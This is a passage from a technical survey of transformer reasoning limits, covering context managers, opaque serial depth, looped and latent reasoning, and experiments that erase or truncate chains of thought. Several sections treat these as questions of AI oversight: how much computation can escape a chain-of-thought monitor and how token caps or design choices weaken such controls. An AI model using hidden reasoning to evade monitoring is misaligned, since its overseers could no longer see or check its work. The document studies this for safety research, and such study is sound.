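A sliding window drops the oldest tokens, which the model may still need. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, had earlier proposed dropping finished work instead. Their model learns to write three marker tokens: one opens a subproblem, one separates the working from the result, and one closes the subproblem. When the closing marker appears, the software deletes the working and the markers and keeps the result. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls in a program.

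Yang and colleagues proved that this method can simulate any Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps and uses $S$ memory cells, with a number of tokens proportional to $T$ and a context proportional to $S$. If the model rewrote its memory after every token, the context would stay short but the work would grow by a factor of about $S$. In the proof, the model rewrites its memory only when the text is more than twice as long as the summary that would replace it, which keeps the work of writing summaries proportional to the rest of the work.

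The PENCIL paper tested small transformers that erase finished work from their context. One task was to decide whether a logical formula containing "for every" and "there exists" is true, which in complexity theory is as hard as Rush Hour. For formulas with ten variables, erasing cut the longest text in view from 151,661 tokens to 649. Another task was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses determine who owns the fish. With a 2,048-token window, a 25-million-parameter model using PENCIL got 97% right, against 25% for the same architecture with an ordinary chain of thought. An ordinary chain for this puzzle can run to about 150,000 tokens, and the software cut off whatever did not fit in the window.

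PENCIL's models learned from traces of a known algorithm, so these results don't show that a model would discover such bookkeeping by itself. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) applies the idea to general reasoning, and reports that training a model to write in a structured format improves its benchmark accuracy, apart from the savings in memory.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar theorem for more realistic transformers, with ordinary attention and coarse rounding. The model writes a stretch of reasoning, then a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The theorem requires the network's depth and width to grow with the logarithm of the memory.

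Their experiment is the most striking evidence I know of in this literature that a short context can carry a long computation.

Researchers trained a small transformer to solve Sudokus by trial and backtracking, in stretches of 512 tokens plus a summary of the search so far. It trained on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens each, then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one million to nine million tokens each. This worked because the search needs no more memory for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one.

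A shorter context also made the algorithm easier to learn. A six-layer model learned it with summaries, but one of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought did badly on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but higher numerical precision did not.

### One model and the software around it

All these theorems let either the context window or the network grow with the problem, but a deployed model has a fixed window, weights and numerical precision. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that theorists often confuse the two settings. Some proofs cover a family of ever larger models, much like a family of circuits with a separate circuit for each input length. Such a proof shows how resources must grow, but not what any single model can do with inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues put Li and Wang's theorem in this group.

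The proofs model a deployed system as three fixed parts, $(T, D, C)$. $T$ is the transformer, with a window of $N$ tokens. $D$ is the decoding rule, which picks the next token from the probabilities that $T$ assigns. $C$ is the context manager, the software that stores the full text, chooses what to put in the window at each step and updates the stored text afterwards. The same transformer can be weak or strong depending on $C$.

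| Context manager | Memory of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces text with a summary when the window is full | Constant |
| Takes one token off the front of the stored text and adds one at the back | Proportional to the input |
| Does the same, but can add two tokens at a time | Unlimited |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Unlimited |
| Lets the model run programs | Unlimited, whatever the model |

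With summaries, the unread part of the input stays outside the window. The model reads until the window is full, replaces what it has read with a summary, and continues. A Turing machine can simulate this with $N$ cells for the window and a fixed amount of working space, reading the input only once. The memory it needs does not grow with the input length $n$, so the system is a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed number of possible states.

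Such a machine can track the twelve-sided die through a list of any length, because it only has to carry the current orientation forward. A single forward pass cannot solve this problem at every length if TC0 differs from NC1. The machine can't, however, check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. It would need a different summary for each possible first string by the time it reached the second, and there are more possible strings than summaries. Cui and colleagues give recognizing palindromes and checking long sums as further examples of problems it can't solve.

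The appending manager also uses the queue trick, but its queue is the stored text, which can be much longer than the window. Cui and colleagues show that a window of two tokens is enough to imitate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the input. A small transformer can compute any function that turns two tokens into one, and Schuurmans and colleagues had shown in 2024 that rules of this form can imitate any such machine. The stored text can't grow under these rules, because each step removes a token and adds at most one. If a step can add two tokens, the text can grow without limit, and the system can compute anything a computer can.

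For these proofs, Cui and colleagues had to exclude managers that can run general algorithms. They remark that if the manager can execute Python programs, the system is fully general regardless of $T$. Python would do the computation even if the transformer were useless. So no theorem about window size can limit what a system with a code-running tool could compute, though a weak model may still fail to write the right program.

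### How much fits in constant memory

"Constant memory" sounds like a severe restriction, so it helps to work out the constant. With a vocabulary of $2^{17}$ tokens (131,072), each token carries 17 bits. A window of one million tokens holds 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The number of different texts that fit in it is

$$(2^{17})^{1{,}000{,}000} = 2^{17{,}000{,}000},$$

which has more than five million digits. Cui and colleagues make the general point that the number of states grows exponentially with the window. A laptop is a finite-state machine too, and nobody expects to exhaust its states.

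The number of possible states also limits running time, but only in principle, because no computer will ever run long enough to reach the limit. If decoding is deterministic and the window is the system's only memory, the model must start repeating itself once it has been through every state.

Constant memory does limit what a model can do when a task depends on information that can't be compressed or recomputed. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool that tosses coins. If the agent later has to report a particular toss, a fixed-size summary must eventually fail. By the calculation above, a 1,000-token summary can record at most 17,000 tosses, and the full window at most 17 million. This is a narrow limit on capability, but better models will not remove it, because coin tosses have no pattern to exploit.

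This limit also disappears when the software changes. Belcak and colleagues note that an agent can solve the coin problem if it has a searchable record of every message. It can then also compare two long documents by tracking its place in each. The number marking its place grows with the length of the documents, so this formally takes more than constant memory, but twenty digits are enough for any existing file. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a change of this kind in Codex, the company's coding agent, which can now keep notes and search its earlier context windows instead of relying on summaries alone. An operator who wants the context window to limit memory therefore has to control everything that can store text and feed it back to the model, including the user's own files.

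### Nominal and effective context

All these calculations treat the context window as perfect memory. Real models often overlook or confuse things in a long text, so their effective context, the length they can use reliably, may be much shorter than the full window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 open models on questions about documents, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. When asked about things that were not in the documents, Llama 3.3 70B invented answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% of the time at 128,000.

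How well a model handles a long context depends on the task. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models word lists about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a run of words with certain properties. Several frontier models did well when asked for one run whose words each contained given letters. Most did much worse when asked for all such runs, though Claude Opus improved. The list still contained only one such run, but the models now had to rule out any others. Runs in alphabetical order were also harder to find, since the model has to compare neighboring words.

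We can't attribute all of this to context. Jain and Velingker generally capped the output at 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the length of the list, so the models could not write out a check of every word. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fell to near chance on logical deductions 22 steps deep, and GPT-5.5 began to decline after 16 steps, both at lengths well within their advertised windows. But the problems became deeper as they became longer, so it is also hard to separate poor use of context from poor reasoning.

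Even where the weakness is real, software can often avoid it by showing the model less text at a time. Belcak and colleagues found that two frontier models mostly kept their accuracy when compaction and selective reading held the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. The weakness also shrinks as models improve. In one test, a model must find and reproduce the right one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. An operator who relied on the older model's errors as a safeguard would have lost most of that protection with the next release.

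## Calculated limits for actual model architectures

Calculating a limit for a particular deployed model requires putting its dimensions into a formula, because theorems about how resources must grow with input size don't establish such a limit on their own.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves one of the few results that can be used to calculate limits for actual architectures, a bound on applying $L$ functions in a row. The prompt contains a lookup table for each function and ends with a query. The model has to look up an entry in the first table, use the result to find an entry in the second, and so on. The tables come in reverse order, so the last one needed is at the start of the prompt. It is also by far the longest. The part of the network that processes this table cannot use the query, because the query comes later, and later positions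 can collect only a limited number of bits from the table in each layer. If the prompt is long enough, $L$ layers cannot collect enough bits to solve the task. One more layer makes the task easy, and so does a chain of thought with $L$ steps, even for a model with a single layer.

How long is long enough? *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* solves the condition for the shortest prompt at which it guarantees failure:

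$$n^* = (H \times d \times p)^{2^{4L}}.$$

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads of dimension 128, and runs at 16 bits. These values give a bound of 57,344 raised to the power $2^{112}$, or about $10^{10^{34.4}}$ tokens. This number has more digits than there are atoms in a million human bodies. Each additional layer multiplies the number of digits by 16, so the bound for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B is about $10^{10^{77.8}}$. An older bound in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) covers only a single layer, and only functions with more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Each layer of a 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter model has over 200 million parameters, so the function would need more possible inputs than that.

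Real models struggle well before they reach this limit. In the same study of Qwen and a Llama model, a chain of thought raised accuracy on math problems by 54 to 68 percentage points, but by at most 4.6 points on general knowledge and school science. A limit on serial computation would produce this pattern, but the prompts are too short for the theorem to explain it.

### Counting dependent operations

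A more direct approach is to count how many operations a model can do one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, researchers at Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable step, such as a token in its chain of thought. They wanted to know how much reasoning someone monitoring the chain could miss. Multiplying this depth by the number of tokens allowed gives an upper limit on the serial computation a model can do under a token cap.

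The definition treats the network as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is then

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network and $P$ over the paths through a circuit. The circuit's size may be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that condition, a giant lookup table could stand in for almost any network and make it look shallow.

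Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The algorithm uses the network's own operations, follows every path from one readable point to the next, and takes the length of the longest path as the bound. Adding up $n$ numbers counts as $\log_2 n$ operations, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

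One example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

1. In the first layer there is only one input, so each neuron needs one multiplication and one check for a negative result, which makes 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition for its four inputs, and a check, which makes 4.
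3. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which makes 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives these upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Depth with $T$ tokens of text | Depth with a full window |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
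| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations to the depth of the 27B model, which is less than 0.2%.

### What a cap of 1,000 tokens allows

If the 27B model writes a chain of 1,000 tokens, it can do at most

$$1{,}000 \times 11{,}662 = 11{,}662{,}000$$

dependent operations, or about 11.7 million. This is a genuine ceiling for one call without tools. It applies at real sizes and needs no unproved conjecture. It also holds for every prompt and for any weights, because the calculation uses only the architecture, so further training can't raise it. A second call that continues the working doubles it.

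It is hard to find a task that the ceiling rules out. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that are meant to be slow, such as squaring a number repeatedly and each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number. If there is no shortcut, a billion rounds would take the 27B model at least 86,000 tokens. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and nobody has even a rough estimate of how many dependent operations are needed for the tasks that worry people, such as finding a flaw in software.

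The figure is also a poor guide to what the model can usefully do with its 11.7 million operations. Most of them add up long lists of products. A sum of 5,000 numbers counts as 13 operations, but it may be only a small part of a step of reasoning. A trained model may also use far less of its depth than the architecture allows.

### Redwood Research's version

The count depends on what a gate may do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, in circuits of up to $10^{26}$ gates. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. With these more powerful gates, the bound for Gemma 3 1B drops from 4,490 to

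$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

The model has 22 layers that attend to only the last 512 tokens and 4 that attend to the whole text. The final 32 operations select the output token. Changing the definition more than halves the result, so comparisons between models under the same definition are more informative than any single figure.

The main purpose of the paper is to settle what counts as readable, which Google DeepMind had left to the user's judgment. An output counts if it meets these conditions:

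- Training on human-made material, which can include code and images as well as text, first taught the model to produce output at that point.
- Practically every token the model can produce there got its meaning from that training.
- Nobody has since modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, since it depends only on the model's design and training plan. However, a chain of thought counts as readable under the rule even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. This matters a great deal for monitoring, but not for a token cap, which limits the number of steps whether or not anyone can read them.

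For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth under this definition is roughly

$$L \times (4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17),$$

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a million tokens of text comes to about 5,340.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly across open models. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

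DeepSeek-V4-Pro stands out among these models because of a small balancing routine unrelated to reasoning. The routine runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers, at 100 operations a time, which adds 12,200 to the model's depth. It works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues call its effect on depth a flaw in their definition. They take the high depth of Kimi-K3, another recent Chinese model, more seriously because it comes from the way the model carries information from token to token.

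### The depth of GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders can't do this calculation for closed models. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). In a looped transformer, the text goes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Some safety researchers feared that models would start to do much more of their reasoning where people can't see it.

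According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on September 2. In his post, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, he said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside the company can calculate the models' depth from this. Sheffield and colleagues also note that Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were shallower than GPT-4. Redwood Research wants AI companies to report opaque serial depth regularly and have outsiders verify it.

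Four days after the post, Pachocki (2026) wrote in a longer essay, *An Alien Mind*, that models were becoming much smarter even without any verbalized reasoning, which he attributed to better pretraining. The essay doesn't repeat the figure, but if depth has really changed by no more than a factor of two since GPT-4, most of the improvement must come from better use of roughly the same number of steps. A token cap would therefore keep the number of operations nearly constant while models do more and more with them.

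### Designs that get more steps out of each token

Changes to the architecture can raise the number of operations as well. Running all of a model's layers $k$ times for each token multiplies its depth by about $k$. Eight loops would raise the limit for 1,000 tokens on a model like Gemma 3 27B from 11.7 million operations to 93 million. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do, and that both looping and using a larger model may reduce the number of reasoning tokens needed. Sixty layers run twice are as deep as 120 layers run once. However, some looped designs can vary the number of loops while the model is in use, whereas adding layers means building another model.

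Continuous latent reasoning lets a model reason without writing tokens. In Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, the vector at the end of one forward pass becomes the input to the next, so the model doesn't have to choose a word in between. Such a model can take 1,000 serial steps without writing anything. These steps would not count toward a cap on written tokens, so the operator would have to count forward passes instead.

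A latent step can still carry much more information than a token. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token.

A full-bandwidth transformer, another recent proposal, combines the two by writing ordinary text and passing vectors alongside it. It can produce what looks like a normal chain of thought while a second line of reasoning runs through the whole context window. It still makes one pass per token, so a token cap limits the number of steps, but it has far more room to carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

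In a model with recurrent layers, limiting output may not be enough to limit serial computation. These layers update a running state at each position and pass it to the next, so the longest path through the computation grows with the length of the text, including the prompt. A longer input therefore makes the computation deeper as well as wider, and a user could give the model more serial steps by adding filler to the prompt. The effect is much smaller in some popular designs that look recurrent, such as Mamba, because a circuit can compute their running state in parallel.

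### Text diffusion

DiffusionGemma, a Google text diffusion model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the current tokens and a vector for every position to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth with and without assuming that people can read what passes between rounds.

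| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the steps between rounds are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces the depth to about a third.

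To find out which assumption is right, Engels and colleagues reduced the information in the vectors. At each position they kept only the model's most likely tokens and flattened out the rest. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, math and science tests when they kept the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the tokens kept in answers to 800 user prompts. With the 3% rule, most matched or resembled the word that ended up in that position or nearby. The top eight included many arbitrary tokens, because the model had often already given its first choice a high probability. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make a future model's vectors harder to read.

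A model with a higher opaque depth can still do less serial computation under the same token cap. Gemma 4 needs 256 passes to write 256 tokens, which allows about 5.4 million dependent operations. DiffusionGemma writes the same number of tokens with at most 608,016, about a ninth as many, though its steps are harder to observe. However, an operator or developer could raise that limit by adding rounds, without making the output longer.

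The figures for Gemma 4 are also a reason for caution when comparing different designs. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The same software gives it an upper bound on depth of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token. These figures don't fit the suggestion in Google DeepMind's earlier paper, based on one test model, that a mixture of experts makes networks shallower. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the software had overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 by about 28% compared with calculations by hand.

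### Circuit size and circuit depth

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) explains why a latent step can do more computation than a token. If a model evaluates a circuit by recording one gate per token, its chain of thought grows with the circuit's size. A latent step can hold the results of many gates, so the model can compute a whole layer of the circuit in each step, and the number of steps matches the circuit's depth.

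For a million rotations of the twelve-sided die, a model that writes one combination per token needs about a million tokens, while a latent reasoner needs about 20 steps. A number of latent steps proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every length $n$, but if TC0 differs from NC1, a number of chain tokens proportional to $\log n$ is not enough for every length.

The general theorem uses the classes TC$^k$, which are like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to $(\log n)^k$. With that many latent steps, a model can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, but with the same number of chain tokens it can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. To prove the limit on chain tokens, Xu and Sato split the chain into blocks of about $\log n$ tokens. By Li and colleagues' result on logarithmic chains, a constant-depth circuit can replace each block, which leaves only $(\log n)^{k-1}$ blocks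 to compute in order.

The vectors must get longer as the circuit gets bigger, so this theorem too gives no figure for a model of fixed size. Latent steps are also worse than written tokens for some problems. A model that writes tokens normally picks them partly at random, and Xu and Sato show that it can use this randomness to estimate quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to color certain maps so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Under standard assumptions, the latent reasoners in their comparison can't do this for some problems because they are deterministic.

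Latent steps can also take more computation. Each loop of a looped transformer recomputes every position in the text, while an ordinary model stores its earlier results and computes only the newest position. A limit on total computation would therefore still restrict a looped model, even if a limit on tokens did not.

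## Experiments that remove or shorten a model's reasoning

Counting dependent operations shows how many steps a model could take, but not how many it needs. Removing the chain of thought is one way to find out. In the basic experiment, a model writes its reasoning as usual, the experimenter replaces that text with something useless, such as a row of dots, and the model must then answer immediately. He et al. ran this experiment on models ranging from two-layer toy transformers to an open model with 32 billion parameters. For some simple tasks, they could also calculate beforehand how far accuracy had to fall.

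### How much a single pass can get right

The calculation rests on the one-pass ceiling. For random inputs $x$ of length $n$ with correct answers $y(x)$, the ceiling is

$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,],$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits with counting gates, depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The limits $d$ and $s$ stay fixed as $n$ grows, since a large enough lookup table would otherwise raise every ceiling to 100%.

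He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if every constant-depth circuit gets some inputs wrong, however rare those inputs are.
- It is average-case serial if, on long inputs, every such circuit gets at least some fixed share wrong.
- It is maximally serial if, on long inputs, no such circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

The maximum accuracy of a shallow circuit depends on the inputs as well as the rule. If nearly every list for the twelve-sided die contains at most three rotations that actually move it, a shallow circuit can pick out those rotations and combine them. Its ceiling is then close to 100%, although every such circuit still fails on some rare lists. For five cups with all 120 arrangements allowed, a circuit can count the moves that make an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the arrangements. Guessing among the other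 60 gives a ceiling of 1/60, twice the rate of blind guessing. With random rotations of the die, this shortcut doesn't help, and the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1/60.

A circuit for the die problem could fail on a few lists and still do well on most. The proof rules this out by showing that any list can be disguised as a random one. Take a list $g_1, \dots, g_n$, pick random rotations $h_0, \dots, h_n$, and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. Neighboring $h$'s cancel, so the new list produces the old result with $h_0^{-1}$ in front and $h_n$ behind, which is easy to undo. If some circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists, a second circuit could disguise one hard list in many ways, run the first circuit on all the disguises in parallel, and identify the true answer from the pattern of results. This second circuit would have constant depth and solve every list,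 which is impossible if TC0 differs from NC1.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

The three theorems hold for any transformer, however it was trained.

Necessity covers erased chains. If the text that replaces the chain doesn't depend on what the chain contained, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, because the model produces its answer in one more forward pass from only the question and the replacement. This holds even if the model used thousands of forward passes on the erased reasoning.

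Depth covers imitation. Let $\eta$ measure how much the model's chains differ from those that some constant-depth process writes, from 0 if the two are indistinguishable to 1 if they never coincide. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

A model that solves 90% of long die problems must therefore write chains at least 0.88 away from anything a shallow process could produce. Developers can train a model to leave out any text that follows from the rest in one pass, but because of this bound they can't reduce the reasoning for a serial task to a fixed number of tokens and keep the accuracy on problems of every length.

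Locality concerns the finished chain. The model produces its answer in one forward pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the chain. If a cap stops the chain early, that final pass must do all the remaining computation.

### Small transformers on the die problem

He and colleagues trained small transformers on random lists of up to 128 rotations. Models that wrote the running result after each rotation answered correctly at every list length. Replacing their chains of thought with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, where random guessing would score 1.7%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% with their chains and about the same as guessing without them.

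A control experiment shows that the drop is weaker confirmation than it appears. The control task uses a clock with 60 positions and only requires adding up the moves, which a shallow circuit can do perfectly. Models trained to write a chain for this task also fell to chance accuracy when the chain was removed. They had learned to copy the answer from the chain, so they failed without one whether or not the task required it.

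Models that never had a chain are more informative. During training they received the correct running result at every position as a target, and at 128 moves they still solved the clock but only guessed at the die. The number of rotations they could track depended on depth:

| Layers | Rotations tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

The two smaller models did better than the 4 and 16 that the pairwise scheme would give, presumably because one layer of attention can combine more than two items. The eight-layer figure is close to the longest list in the comparison, so it may understate what such a model can do.

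He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only every second, fourth or eighth running result, or at wider intervals. These models all stayed at chance, and only a chain with one step per rotation worked. Four layers were enough to track about 30 rotations in a single pass, so depth can't explain the failure. Training without a target for every step probably never found the solution. An operator who saw only the results with chains would conclude that the task needs one token per rotation, when the architecture needs far fewer.

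### Qwen3 under a cap

The researchers gave the same problem, in plain words, to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, listed the rotations, and gave a table showing where each rotation leads from each orientation. They capped the models' reasoning at various lengths from 0 to 2,048 tokens and then forced an answer.

Caps below 512 tokens left the models at roughly the guessing rate. With no chain, or with filler in its place, no model got more than 3% right at any length. But the models also did badly with their chains, as the results for Qwen3-32B show:

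| Items in the list | Die, with chain | Clock, with chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 60% |
| 6 | 37% | 32% |
| 8 | 29% | 14% |
| 16 | 4% | 1% |

He and colleagues interpret the decline on the die as the one their Depth theorem predicts. This is hard to accept because accuracy fell at least as fast on the clock, where the ceiling is 100%. However, the clock used the same names and the same kind of table, so the models may not have treated the task as simple addition. The lists are also too short for the theorem to matter, since 16 rotations need only four layers under the pairwise scheme. Even the "full" chains were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the published scores don't separate wrong lookups from chains that hit this limit.

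The researchers had expected erasure to add almost no wall-clock time, but they report that this was wrong. They also report that their theorems set an upper bound on accuracy but don't predict how far accuracy falls on easier tasks.

### Competition mathematics without the chain

Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME, a harder American contest for school students, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 69 points on the 2025 problems and 82 points on the 2024 problems.

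Without their chains of thought, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500 problems, and the largest model did best. The share of problems that depended on the chain was about the same at every size. So the larger models solved more problems without a chain, but their chains also let them solve more of the harder ones.

These losses are large, but nobody knows the ceiling for either benchmark. The definition hardly applies to them, because it describes what happens as inputs grow, not performance on a fixed set of 500 problems. The models had also learned to answer after reasoning, so some of the loss may come from being unused to answering without it.

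Truncation is closer to what a cap does. When the researchers kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, accuracy closely followed how often the correct answer had already appeared:

| Part of the chain kept | Answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |

When its written reasoning was cut short, the model seldom completed the remaining steps without writing them out. This doesn't quite test a cap on reasoning length, because the model wrote each chain with no warning that it would be cut. A model that is told its limit may write more briefly, as GPT-5.2 did when Tomlinson and colleagues set a 200-word limit.

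Shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because one sentence still contained the full answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. He and colleagues interpret such drops cautiously, since they built two models that write identical chains but react in opposite ways to shuffling. A drop in accuracy after a shuffle or a cut may therefore show only that the model can't use the damaged text.

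### Newer models do more without a chain

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has measured since late 2025 what models can do when they have to answer immediately. He began with 907 mostly easy competition problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without a chain of thought and about 91% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Its score without a chain of thought rose to 51% when he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem as filler. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect.

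Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, then tested models on questions that chain facts together. For example, "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" requires two facts. The second lookup can't start until the first is done, so these questions test serial work more directly than arithmetic does. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-fact questions and 3.9% of three-fact questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% and 18% correctly, and these scores rose to 60% and 34% with filler.

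Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the reply himself and marked as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. He thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

Every model was at or near chance on questions with four facts. But Opus 4.5 solved more than 75% of four-step questions when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated them along with the problem. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from recalling obscure facts inside the network rather than from a limit on depth.

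Models have outperformed predictions about what they can do without a chain of thought. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao expected models to keep struggling to combine facts, and asked whether any model by 2026 could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without a chain of thought. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models in the same spirit. One task was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and another was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of their results:

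| Model | Arithmetic, no chain | With filler | Multiplication, no chain | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

For anyone relying on a cap, the difference between the last two rows matters more than the filler. Banning all reasoning would have stopped GPT-5.2 on most of these problems and GPT-5.5 on almost none. However, OpenAI doesn't let users write the start of a reply, which may have biased both models' scores, and Baherwani and colleagues advise against ranking models by these figures.

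### Why filler adds width

Filler works differently from a chain of thought, although it looks like one with the meaning removed. The experimenter chooses the filler in advance, so the model can process all of it in the same pass as the question. Like any longer input, filler adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but no further sequential steps.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that rows of dots helped transformers on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only after special training with dots. Greenblatt found that newer models benefit without such training.

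Extra positions can still help with a task that has several sequential steps, because they can combine neighboring steps in pairs, as in the cups example. But a model with filler is still bound by the limit on what it can compute in one pass.

Under this account, filler should work only if it comes after the question, because each position can attend to earlier text but not later text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) confirmed this for open models on four kinds of task. A result from Baherwani and colleagues fits this account less well. When they stopped the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, the gain on one version of the multiplication task remained. The model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model directed its attention.

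The kind of filler also affects accuracy. When the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colors, one Qwen model's multiplication score fell from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model dropped the short answer format and started writing at length.

### Training a model to reason internally

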